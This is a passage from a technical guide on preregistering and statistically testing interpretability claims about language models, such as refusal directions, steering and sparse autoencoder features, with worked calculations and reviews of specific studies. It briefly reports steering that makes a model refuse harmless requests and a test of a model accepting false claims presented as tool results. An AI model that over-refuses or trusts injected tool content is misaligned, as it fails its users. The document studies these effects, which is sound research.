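| Run a known refusal direction at two strengths | Rises of 45 and 20 points | Both clear 10, so the test can go ahead |
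| Compute the sample size | 182 requests for 80% power | Plan 200, each from a different prompt family |
| Compute the minimum detectable effect | 17.6 points | Accept that the test will often miss smaller effects |
| Freeze | | Record the directions, prompts, code and decision rule |

The decision rule is that the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval must exceed 10 points. The sample size also depends on how much the outcome varies between requests. If steering makes the model switch from answering to refusing on 20% of requests, and the other way on 2%, the average change is 18 points and the standard deviation is 43.3 points. Then

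$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times 43.3}{18-10}\right)^2 \approx 182$$

Here 1.645 comes from the 95% interval and 0.842 from the 80% power. With 200 requests, the standard error is 3.06 points, so the estimate has to reach about 15 points to pass. An estimate of 16 would pass even though it is below the minimum detectable effect.

The number of requests needed rises steeply as the expected effect approaches the threshold. If the team expected a true effect of 12 points, it would need about 2,250 requests. It might then prefer to test a weaker claim, such as that the effect is above zero.

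The random directions might behave differently on the confirmatory requests, so the team can freeze a rule instead of a number. Under this rule, the team runs the same 200 random directions on the new requests, takes the 95th percentile and adds 4 points. The candidate's result can't influence this threshold because the calculation doesn't use it.

### What refusal reads: a registered example

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a preprint from September 2026, used this kind of procedure. The study examined whether a model's decision to refuse draws on its broad representation of right and wrong or only on a narrower representation of harm. It covered OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

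Reblitz-Richardson computed three moral directions, each from a different collection of moral and neutral texts. The study then measured the share of the refusal direction's length, from 0 to 1, that lies inside the three-dimensional subspace they span. To count as moral, the refusal direction needed a share at least 0.05 above the null, which was the 95th percentile for covariance-matched random directions. The registration fixed this margin before any of the directions had been computed. For the positive control, the study measured how much of each moral direction lay in the space spanned by the other two.

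| OLMo-3 version | Null | Threshold | Refusal direction | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before chat training | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Chat model | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.52 to 0.64 |

The chat model's result is clear. The base model's depends on the margin, since 0.33 is above the null but 0.01 below the threshold. The paper doesn't explain why the margin is 0.05, although registering it beforehand meant it couldn't be chosen to produce this result. The choice of null mattered even more. A random direction drawn evenly from OLMo-3's 4,096 dimensions would typically have only about 0.03 of its length inside the subspace. Both versions would easily have passed against that null.

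The measure failed at the token where the model is about to begin its answer, which the study calls the decision site. In OLMo-3, the positive control scored 0.40 to 0.47 there, below the null of 0.557. Since moral directions scored lower than random ones, a low score for refusal at that token would have been uninterpretable.

The cause was that activations at the decision site vary in few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

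$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis of the activations. The ratio is 100 if 100 axes have equal variance, and close to 1 if one axis dominates. At OLMo-3's decision site it was 14.7. A three-dimensional subspace takes up about a fifth of a space with that many dimensions, so a typical random direction has $\sqrt{3/14.7} \approx 0.45$ of its length inside the subspace.

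The study therefore added a gate that ruled out this measure wherever the participation ratio was below 30. All four decision sites failed, with ratios from 8.6 to 14.7, while the tokens containing the request had ratios above 33. But on GPT-OSS the gate's result conflicted with that of the positive control, which scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48.

In the companion note on methods, Reblitz-Richardson keeps the threshold of 30 only as a historical value. The ratio can't exceed the number of samples minus one, so a fixed threshold can reject a healthy position in a small sample. With 64 samples, some positions had ratios of 22 to 29, even though these were higher than their own null predicted. The note instead compares the ratio with reference values from the same data and bases the decision on the positive control.

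The study's main causal result comes only from OLMo-3 and rests on 42 pairs of similar requests, 23 from the original run and 19 from a replication. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between the two requests in a pair and measured the shift along the refusal direction, then repeated this with only part of the moral subspace. Copying the largest part, which had 16 dimensions, reproduced 24% of the full effect on refusal (95% interval 13% to 41%) and 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. This 9-point difference was within the 10 points allowed by the registered rule, so Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal depends on harm and little else in the moral subspace.

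This is suggestive evidence about one model. The estimate of 24% falls just within the tolerance, but its interval extends well outside it. A direct test of whether refusal uses less of the moral subspace than judgement was inconclusive (difference 0.21, interval −0.07 to 0.39). This was expected, because the registered power calculation showed that the test needed about 140 pairs. The 19 new pairs were also inconclusive when analysed alone. In Llama, refusal seemed to use moral content broadly, so the finding doesn't generalise to all four models.

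According to Appendix E, each of the three lines of work had a plan in a public repository before its main results, followed by dated amendments. Reblitz-Richardson committed each amendment before rerunning the analysis it changed, but often after seeing a result that looked wrong. Changes made after seeing a result are closer to documented deviations than to amendments in the strict sense. One of them moved a comparison between Llama and OLMo-3 from layer 16 to layer 12, because whether Llama would refuse seemed to be determined before layer 16. This changed a measure of asymmetry in Llama from +0.82 to −0.28. The reason for the move is plausible, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that several layers would have met the same condition. Because the change is documented, readers can see that the layer 12 result is partly exploratory.

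### Claims that there is no effect

Failing to reach a threshold doesn't show that an effect is absent. To claim that there is no meaningful effect, a team needs to choose equivalence bounds in advance, which are the ends of the range of effects it will treat as negligible. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against each bound. The claim is supported if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds.

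In the invented steering example, the smallest effect that matters is 8 points, so the equivalence bounds could be −8 and +8. Suppose a useless direction makes the model switch to refusing on 5% of the 200 requests and switch to answering on another 5%. The 90% interval then extends 3.7 points on either side of the estimate. The team could claim equivalence if the estimate lay between about −4.3 and +4.3.

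Some researchers check whether a steering direction is safe by calculating its cosine with the refusal direction, assuming that a low value means the steering direction won't affect refusal. Ong and colleagues tested whether the cosine predicts the measured effect on refusal in three models. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the upper limits of the 95% intervals were +0.06, +0.15 and +0.19. These intervals rule out the moderate positive correlation that the safety check would need.

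This result does not show that the correlation is zero. Ong and colleagues tested for equivalence to zero with bounds of −0.2 and +0.2, and the test failed in every model (p ≥ 0.28). They had 46 to 51 steering directions per model, but even with one for each of the 66 behaviours other than refusal, and a correlation of exactly zero, the 90% interval would have run from −0.204 to +0.204, just outside the bounds. A calculation beforehand would have shown that the planned design could not have established equivalence within these bounds.

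*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also claims that a connection is absent without setting an equivalence bound. It compares the direction for deciding to refuse with the direction for moral judgement, and reports cosines of 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.32 in Qwen. Both are below thresholds of about 0.46, and the paper treats them as evidence that the two decisions are separate, though it calls the Qwen result marginal. It therefore uses a threshold for detecting a connection to conclude that there is none. That conclusion needed another bound, set at the cosine below which the directions count as separate.

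### Screening many features

Researchers who screen thousands of features at once can control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings among everything they select. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and selects the first $k$ results. Here $q$ is the tolerated rate. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

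Ong and colleagues used this correction with $q = 0.05$ to screen for side effects of steering. In Gemma-3-4B, they tested about 3,400 pairs of behaviours and selected 1,124. An uncorrected 5% threshold could have produced about 170 false positives if none of the effects had been real. With the correction, they could expect at most about 56 false positives among the 1,124. A selected side effect might still be too small to matter, because the procedure uses only the p-values.

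*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a different method to the features of a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features and asked which of them carried information about whether a film review was positive. The method creates an artificial copy, or "knockoff", of each feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but no information of their own about the reviews. A classifier receives both sets, and each feature's score $W_j$ is its weight minus the weight of its copy.

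A useless feature is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are luck. The method chooses the lowest cutoff $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features exceeded it. The formula holds only if no more than 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

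Enkhbayar writes that researchers could report at most 10% of the 129 selected features as false. The method guarantees this only on average over many repetitions, so any one list might contain more. The guarantee also requires copies that match the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar based the copies on a normal distribution, which poorly matches features that are zero on most inputs, such as one selected feature that was active in only 5% of reviews. As with a probe, researchers must still intervene on a selected feature to show that the model uses it.

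The paper also concludes that the 75% of features it did not select are noise or spurious correlations. The procedure limits false positives among the selected features, but not the number of real features it misses. Calling the other 383 features noise would require an equivalence bound for each.

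## Keeping discovery data apart from confirmation data

A threshold fixed in advance offers little protection if a team applies it to the data that suggested the finding. In 2009, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues named this problem circular analysis, or "double dipping". It occurs when researchers use the same dataset to select something, such as a brain region, and then to measure it. Kriegeskorte's group checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them.

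Using the same data for selection and testing is harmless only if the selection could not influence the result when there is no effect. For example, a team could pick the layer where activations vary most, without looking at which prompts the model refused. If it picks the layer where activations differ most between refused and answered prompts, it has to measure that difference on other prompts.

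### A direction that separates its own prompts

Circularity can be severe even if a team tries only one layer and one method. Suppose a team assigns 256 prompts to two groups of 128 by tossing a coin, and subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's. The groups don't differ in any real way. But each prompt has pulled its own group's mean slightly towards itself, and these small pulls add up over thousands of dimensions. If activations vary independently and equally in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ prompts per group, the distance between the group means in standard deviations is about

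$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{128}} = 8$$

A cutoff halfway between the means would sort essentially all 256 prompts correctly. On new prompts, it would be right half the time.

Real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, so the illusion is weaker. With 33 equally important dimensions, the groups would be 0.72 standard deviations apart and the cutoff would sort about 64% of the original prompts correctly. That score might be more misleading than a perfect one, because it looks like a modest real effect.

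### How new the new data are

A team can avoid circularity by testing its finding on data it did not use for discovery. The claims it can confirm this way depend on how the new data differ from the old.

| What is new | What stays the same | Claim that a pass can support |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the old templates | Wording patterns, kinds of request, model | The finding holds for this model on prompts written this way |
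| Prompt families | Model | It holds for this model on this kind of request, however users word it |
| Training seeds | Architecture, data, training recipe | This recipe tends to produce it |
| Checkpoints | Developer and much of the training | It survives these changes in training |
| Model families | Public text and common training methods | It holds across families like those tested |

A training seed sets a model's random starting weights and usually the order of its training data, so using a new seed requires training the model again. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, such as the version before chat training or the next release. Ten checkpoints from one training run share most of their training history, so they can't count as ten independent models.

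Confirmation requires new prompts as well as new models. If a team tests its discovery prompts on a second model, it learns whether the finding carries over to that model, but a peculiarity of the prompts may still be producing the result in both models.

The team also has to decide whether to freeze the vector or the procedure for finding and applying it. It can often apply the same vector to a later checkpoint of the same model, but the vector has no particular meaning in a model from another family. To test a model from another family, the team has to freeze the procedure, including the contrast prompts, the rule for choosing a layer and the rule for setting the steering strength, so the test evaluates the procedure rather than a particular direction.

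### From one model to many

A single model can show that a mechanism is possible. It can also refute a universal claim, as GPT-OSS-20B did for the claim that the standard method finds a working refusal direction in every chat model. But it says very little about how common a mechanism is. Suppose a team draws $k$ models at random from some population and all of them show the effect. The lower 95% confidence limit for the share of models that have it is $0.05^{1/k}$:

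| Models tested, all showing the effect | Lower limit for the share in the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models. Researchers choose models with open weights and a manageable size rather than sampling at random, so the true uncertainty is larger than it would be for a random sample of 13.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that models with the same behaviour can differ in mechanism, both among recurrent networks and among language models. A team therefore can't conclude that a second model refuses for the same reason as the first just because it refuses the same requests. The paper also proposes using a pilot to predict how many experiments a claim about mechanism will need, so that researchers can register that number with the claim.

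Researchers can test claims about a whole population of networks if they can afford to train new ones. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), did this with Elman networks, a small and old type of recurrent network. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of the network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input. Bugaud calls the procedure Predict-Intervene-Validate:

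- **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on new networks.
- **Intervene.** Change the relevant weights or activations by different amounts, with controls, and report the size of the effect.
- **Validate.** Check whether the claim holds under conditions unlike the original ones, without adjusting any settings.

On 300 fresh networks, the registered test had a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 92.0%. Altering the hypothesised mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

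Bugaud started with 15 candidate hypotheses, and 13 of them failed their registered thresholds. The two passes wouldn't be remarkable by themselves, because if all 15 hypotheses had been useless and each had a 5% chance of passing, two or more would have passed 17% of the time. The case for the mechanism depends on the precision and recall in new networks and on the interventions.

Few teams could train 300 chat models. A team could instead fine-tune many copies of one base model, which would support claims about what that fine-tuning does to that model. The result is not direct evidence about refusal or deception, but it shows how much stronger a claim can be when the unit of observation is the trained network rather than the prompt.

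### Ways to divide the data

Most teams have a limited set of prompts and must divide them between discovery and confirmation. Different ways of dividing them prevent different leaks of information from the confirmation data into the analysis.

In a single split, the team sets some prompts aside before any analysis, makes all its choices on the rest, and uses the reserved prompts once. This prevents a layer or direction that came out best by luck from keeping its inflated score. The team should split by prompt family, so that all rewordings of a request stay on the same side. If it randomly divides the earlier set of 500 prompts, which reword 25 basic requests, nearly every request will end up on both sides. A direction that has picked up some quirk of those 25 requests would then pass. Information can also leak through anything the team calculates from all the prompts, such as an average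 it subtracts from every activation or a rule for excluding outliers.

A single split between discovery and confirmation data may happen to be favourable, especially with few prompts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) used five random splits to guard against this when testing which activations make the best steering directions. One option is to average the activations over answers that already show the desired behaviour, such as answers full of emojis. Another is to instruct the model to behave that way and use the activation at the last token before it answers.

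In their main comparison, Ye and colleagues tried many combinations of source layer, steering layer and strength, and reported the best score for each option. They acknowledge that these scores may overstate what a single combination chosen in advance would achieve. As a check, they chose all three settings using some of the questions and measured success on the rest. The table shows how much more often steering succeeded with the last-token activation than with the averaged answers.

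| Model | Advantage with the best settings on all questions | Advantage on held-out questions | Uncertainty interval, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 points | 19.8 points | 14.7 to 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 points | 28.7 points | 21.9 to 35.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.5 points | 28.1 points | 20.8 to 34.8 |

The advantage shrank by only 8–9%. A prompt that combined an instruction with worked examples did even better on held-out questions, beating the averaged answers by 25.3 to 41.4 points. Both options in each comparison had gone through the same search, so some of the exaggeration probably cancelled out, and the individual success rates may have shrunk more than the advantage did.

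A question used to choose settings in one split can be used for testing in another, so the five splits don't count as five replications. Ye and colleagues allowed for this with intervals that account for variation across splits, targets and questions. The splits also keep only the choice of settings separate from the test questions. Ye and colleagues seem to have decided which comparisons were central after seeing results on the full set of questions, and they used the same models, target behaviours and judge throughout. The check therefore supports a claim about new questions of the same kind.

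A team with 200 prompts can use cross-fitting if it doesn't want to set aside a quarter of them for confirmation. It divides the prompts into five groups of 40, computes the direction from four groups, tests it on the fifth, and rotates until it has tested on every group. All 200 prompts contribute to the result, and no prompt influences the direction tested on it. But the procedure produces five slightly different directions, so the average result measures how well the method works, not how well any one direction does. And if the team dislikes the result, changes the method and repeats the rotation, it has used every prompt to guide its choices and has none left for confirmation.

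Reserved data gradually lose their value as a team reuses them, even if it only checks one accuracy figure each time. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed this in 2015 with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 reserved examples, and labels unrelated to the data. They selected the variables that appeared to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored about 63% on the reserved examples, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

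Their remedy was to put an algorithm between the analyst and the reserved data. The analyst submits a question, such as the accuracy of a classifier. If the answers from the training and reserved data roughly agree, the algorithm returns only the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the reserved data. If they disagree by more than a threshold, it returns the reserved answer with random noise added, and counts this toward a limit on such answers. With this protection, the reserved data correctly showed an accuracy of about 50%.

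This method suits large datasets. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 percentage points with 10,000 examples. If the threshold scales with the inverse square root of the sample size, it would be about 28 points for 200 prompts, which is too coarse for most studies of refusal. Teams with a few hundred prompts would do better to write new ones for the confirmatory test.

### Two behavioural studies that reused data

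Two large 2026 studies of safety behaviour pre-registered their plans but reused discovery data. Neither examined the models' internals, but researchers who study activations could easily make the same mistakes.

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten language-model agents in an increasingly coercive situation. Some agents received an extra instruction to refuse harm and protect others. Fukui counted keywords in the conversations and combined the counts into an index of "collective pathology". In the first study, giving more agents the instruction lowered the index in English but raised it in Japanese. That study was exploratory, as Fukui states in the methods section, although he describes all four studies as preregistered in the abstract.

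The second study covered 16 languages in two stages. In Stage 1, Fukui compared groups in which no agents had the instruction with groups in which all of them did. The index rose in eight languages and fell in the other eight. Fukui then registered the hypotheses 17 minutes before starting to collect data for Stage 2, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the agents had the instruction. The short interval doesn't matter, because the plan still predates those data. Fukui also used Stage 1 to fix the two groups of languages and the scale of the index, so the Stage 2 results could not influence them.

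Some of Fukui's evidence is circular. Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by whether the index rose or fell, so the groups could not have overlapped. Fukui then reports that they separated completely in Stage 1 (p < .001), with averages 2.66 standard deviations apart. Random numbers drawn from a normal distribution around zero and sorted into positive and negative also have averages about 2.65 standard deviations apart.

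The registered test of a second index, which measures "dissociation", used all 1,174 runs from both stages. Most of its information came from Stage 1. A run's contribution to estimating a slope is proportional to the squared distance between its dose and the average dose, which here was 50%. With equal numbers of runs at each dose, Stage 1's share is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5^2}{2 \times 0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.50}{0.58} \approx 86\%$$

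The abstract gives the same total of 1,174 runs for the comparison between the two groups of languages, so Fukui apparently also used the runs that defined the groups to confirm the difference between them. Fukui could have tested both hypotheses on the Stage 2 runs alone, but the standard error of the slope would have been about 2.7 times as large, and the effects might not have been significant.

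Fukui also predicted that dissociation would rise more steeply in languages from countries where people accept unequal power. Stage 1 had suggested this predictor, with a correlation of 0.56, and the registered threshold was 0.3. The final correlation, using the same 16 languages as Stage 1, was 0.47 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.79), which Fukui counted as support. Even on new data, a predictor unrelated to the outcome would exceed 0.3 about 13% of the time with 16 languages.

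*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models' scores on safety benchmarks change when the models run inside a scaffold, which is software that wraps a model in a larger process. The main study was registered before data collection and covers 60,112 responses. Two scaffolds made little difference on average. A third, which splits each question into parts and sends them to the model separately, lowered the measured safety rate by 7.3 percentage points.

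Gringras registered a separate plan for a follow-up experiment on what causes such effects. The plan called for a fresh sample of questions, but the 600 questions that Gringras used (300 about social bias and 300 about common misconceptions) were also in the main dataset. The 14,400 new responses therefore can't show whether a pattern depends on those particular questions. They may also differ little from the earlier responses, since all but one of the models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable. Gringras discloses the overlap, did not run the registered tests, and presents the results as purely descriptive.

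Gringras was similarly careful with an experiment on question format. The main results suggested that the third scaffold lowered scores because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Gringras fixed the design of a new experiment before running it, but still labelled it exploratory because the idea came from the earlier results. This label is cautious, because a confirmatory test can use an idea from old data if the plan is fixed beforehand and the data are new.

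Fukui and Gringras differ mainly in how they labelled their studies. Fukui presented a largely exploratory dataset as a confirmatory test, whereas Gringras lost the fresh sample and stopped claiming that the study was confirmatory.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

A team can reach a false conclusion even with new data if it watches the results and stops when it likes them. Suppose it calculates an ordinary 95% interval from all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops as soon as an interval excludes zero. If there is no effect, the team will wrongly report one about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

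Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (UAI 2026) estimates the average of a score over declared prompts and interventions. The score can be any measure between 0 and 1, such as whether the model refuses. The method includes confidence intervals that remain valid however often a team checks the results.

If a team fixes the number of trials in advance, it can use a standard bound that assumes only that the trials are independent and the score stays between 0 and 1. For a 95% interval that extends 0.05 on either side of the estimate, it needs

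$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. The interval after trial $n$ receives a share $\delta_n$, and its half-width is $b_n$:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

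The shares add up to 0.05 even if the experiment never ends, so the team can check the results continuously. However, after 738 trials the half-width is about 0.109, more than twice that of the fixed design, and the team would need about 4,170 trials to reduce it to 0.05.

### Betting against a value

Much of that cost is avoidable, because the simple sequence allows for scores that vary as much as possible. If a model gives the same result in nearly every trial, far fewer trials are enough. Asiaee uses a method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that takes advantage of this by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed value $m$ of the true average. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after $n$ trials has

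$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score in trial $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet, which the gambler chooses using only earlier trials. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore reject every value of $m$ for which the gambler's money has reached 20 units. The remaining values form the confidence sequence.

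Suppose a simplified network agrees with the original in every trial, and the team wants to show that the two agree more than 90% of the time. Asiaee caps the bet at one half, so each agreement multiplies the gambler's money by at most $1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.9) = 1.05$. Reaching 20 units therefore takes at least 62 agreements in a row. In Asiaee's experiments, where the bets start at zero and grow, an exact copy of the network needed 64 trials, compared with 889 under the simple sequence.

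The savings were similar for imperfect explanations. The table compares the number of trials needed to show that a score exceeds a threshold. Recovery is the share of GPT-2 small's normal behaviour on indirect object identification that returns when researchers restore a circuit's activations.

| Explanation | Claim | Simple sequence | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-recognition network cut to half the units in one layer | Agreement of at least 90% | 1,141 | 64 |
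| The same network | Agreement of at least 95% | 6,888 | 252 |
| Circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small | Recovery of at least 90% | 1,875 | 102 |
| The same circuit | Recovery of at least 95% | Not reached in 2,000 | 357 |

Asiaee also tested the guarantee in 500 simulated experiments, checking the interval after every 10 trials and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The betting intervals with a nominal 95% guarantee contained the true value 96.6% of the time. The simple intervals always contained it, which shows that they are wider than necessary.

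Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem to break the explanation. Asiaee permits this by giving less weight to results from the over-sampled interventions, so the average still describes the declared distribution. But in one borderline case, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 3,800 trials to confirm 90% agreement, compared with 1,217 for ordinary sampling.

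The guarantee covers one estimand that the team chose beforehand. If the team follows 20 circuits and reports the best, Asiaee recommends dividing the 5% risk among all 20. The trials must also be independent draws from the declared prompts.

### A significance level chosen after the data

The gambler's money is an example of an e-value, a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. A large e-value is evidence of an effect, and a team can claim significance at level $\alpha$ if the e-value is at least $1/\alpha$. The 5% level therefore requires an e-value of at least 20.

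In *Beyond Neyman–Pearson* (2024), the statistician Peter Grünwald showed that e-values allow researchers to choose the significance level after seeing the data. To see what this guarantees, give each false claim a penalty of $1/\alpha$, so that a false claim at the 0.05 level costs 20 and one at the 0.001 level costs 1,000. If there is no effect and the team fixed its level in advance, the average penalty is at most 1. Now suppose it calculates a p-value and reports the strictest of the levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that the p-value meets. The average penalty rises to

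$$\frac{0.001}{0.001} + \frac{0.009}{0.01} + \frac{0.04}{0.05} = 2.7$$

With an e-value, the average penalty stays at or below 1 however the team chooses the level. The team may claim significance at level $\alpha$ only if the e-value is at least $1/\alpha$, so the penalty can never exceed the e-value, which averages at most 1. This guarantee covers only the average penalty, so more than 1% of claims may be false among the occasions when a team chooses the 0.01 level.

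The flexibility has a price. In the earlier example of 10 refusals in 50 requests, the p-value was 0.025. Suppose the team had decided beforehand to bet that the candidate direction raises the refusal rate from 10% to 20%. Its e-value is how much more probable the result is at 20% than at 10%:

$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right)^{10}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\right)^{40} \approx 9.2$$

This ratio supports a claim at the 0.11 level but is well below the 20 needed for the 0.05 level. The team also has to choose the 20% rate before seeing these 50 answers. If it picked the rate that best fitted the result, the ratio would average more than 1 when there was no effect, so it would not be an e-value.

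For the same reason, using e-values doesn't make it valid to choose an estimand after seeing the results. Suppose a team calculates e-values for 20 useless directions, and each e-value independently has a 5% chance of being 20 and is otherwise 0. Each is valid because its average is 1. But the largest will be 20 in 64% of experiments, so it averages 12.8 and isn't valid. The team could instead use the average of all 20, which is valid, but it would be only 1 if one direction scored 20 and the others 0.

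A threshold for the size of an effect differs from a significance level. If a valid interval for a single estimand chosen in advance lies entirely above 6 percentage points, a team can say that the effect exceeds 6 points, even if it picked that number after seeing the data. But it can't use the same data to show that 6 points is enough to matter for safety, because a threshold set to fit the result will always be met, whatever the significance level.

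## Writing and freezing the plan

Before a confirmatory test produces results, the team writes a single plan that states the threshold and every other choice the results could influence. The team then freezes the plan by fixing its text so that any later change is visible.

### What the plan contains

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drew up lists of questions for language researchers to answer before starting a study. They treated an experiment on a language model much like one in psychology, with the model as the participant and its output as the data. Their questions cover the hypotheses, the variables and how to measure them, the software and settings, the dataset and how to split it, and the analysis. They also ask how familiar the researchers are with the dataset, and how far their hypotheses come from working with it.

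Researchers often reuse public datasets, so they can rarely claim to have seen no data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish the dataset, the model's output, and human judgements of that output. They think it is usually fine to register a plan when the dataset already exists, as long as the outputs and judgements don't exist yet. In interpretability, activations are a fourth kind of data. A team that has plotted the activations for its test prompts has seen some of its results, even if the model hasn't answered any of them.

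The plan should begin by stating what the team has already seen. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether compressing three small chat models changes how often they comply with harmful requests. Before registering the main test, Kaya had run a pilot on 150 of its 562 prompts. Kaya disclosed this, so readers can look at the other 412 prompts separately, and the results held on those.

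The plan also has to identify the exact model and inputs. Llama's chat template inserts the current date into every prompt, so Kaya fixed that date to keep runs on different days comparable. Researchers have less control over a model they can access only through a company's servers. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested how often Claude Opus 5 accepts a false claim presented as a tool result. The model accepted 14 of 24 on 9 August and 7 of 24 on 13 August. Anthropic's interface gave the model's name but not its exact version, so Bronder couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the difference was chance.

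The plan needs to state what happens if each gate fails. Kaya registered a minimum agreement of 0.60, measured by Cohen's kappa, between the model that judged the answers and a human reader (Kaya). Agreement fell below this for two of the three models tested, so Kaya gave priority to the human labels. This changed the estimate of how much compression raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 6.2 percentage points, based on the judge model's labels, to 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4).

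A team that has explored thoroughly should find the plan easier to write. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes graduate students who tried out a registration form for machine learning and struggled most with its first part, where they had to turn a broad problem into a concrete specification. A long plan leaves researchers less freedom, but few readers will check the study against it. The plan for one study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) takes up 77,516 bytes, equivalent to roughly 12,000 words of ordinary prose.

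### A sample plan

The plan below continues the invented example of a direction that seems to make a chat model refuse harmless requests. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Already seen | We tried 60 settings on 1,000 exploratory requests. The best raised refusals by 25 points. Nobody has run the model on the confirmatory requests. |
| Hypothesis | Adding the direction raises refusals of harmless requests by more than 10 points. |
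| Estimand | Refusal rate with the direction added at layer 14, minus the rate with no change, over harmless English requests from the declared bank, as a careful human reader would judge it |
| Model | One named chat model, identified by a hash of its weights, with a fixed chat template. The model always picks the most likely next token and stops after 256 tokens. |
| Prompts | 200 requests, one each from 200 prompt families, drawn after the freeze from a new bank of 2,000 families |
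| Code | One named version of the code, with hashes of the direction and the judge's instructions |
| Exclusions | None. Incoherent text counts as not refusing, and we report how often it occurs. We repeat runs that crash. |
| Threshold | The whole 90% confidence interval must lie above 10 points. |
| Sample size and stopping | 200 requests, each run with and without the direction. We look at the results once, after the last run. |
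| Gate: intervention | Logs must show that the code added the direction in all 200 treated runs. |
| Gate: positive control | A known refusal direction, at the weaker of its two exploratory strengths, must pass the same threshold. |
| Gate: null | The 95th percentile for 200 random directions must stay below 10 points on the new requests. |
| Gate: judge | Kappa between the judge and two human readers must reach 0.7 on 100 responses. Otherwise people label all 400. |

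The team also decides in advance which sentence it may write under each outcome. It uses one 90% interval to choose between these sentences, because the interval's lower end is the one-sided 95% limit from the earlier example.

| Outcome | Permitted sentence |
|---|---|
| The intervention, control or null gate fails | "The test was invalid because this gate failed, and we draw no conclusion about the direction." |
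| Interval entirely above 10 | "Adding this direction at layer 14 raised this model's refusals of harmless requests by more than 10 points." |
| Interval entirely between −8 and 8 | "Any effect of this direction on these refusals is too small to matter." |
| Interval entirely below −8 | "Adding this direction lowered these refusals by more than 8 points." |
| Anything else | "The test did not establish an effect of more than 10 points." |

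Whatever the outcome, the team cannot call the vector *the* refusal direction, because the test covers only the effect of adding it. The fourth row is needed because predictions sometimes come out backwards. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a registered study of sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma, found the reverse of the pattern it set out to support.

### Three failed gates in one study

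In *Located but Not Releasable*, a single-author preprint from August, Xun (2026) carried out a plan with gates and fixed sentences over several stages. The study used a transformer with 25.7 million parameters and a 41-token vocabulary. The model reads observations from an invented world and predicts how one variable would change if someone set another to a given value. In some of these worlds, the correlation and the causal effect have opposite signs. Xun had earlier reported that the model follows the correlation in such worlds, even though a probe can read the causal structure from its activations. The new study tested whether an intervention could make the model use that structure.

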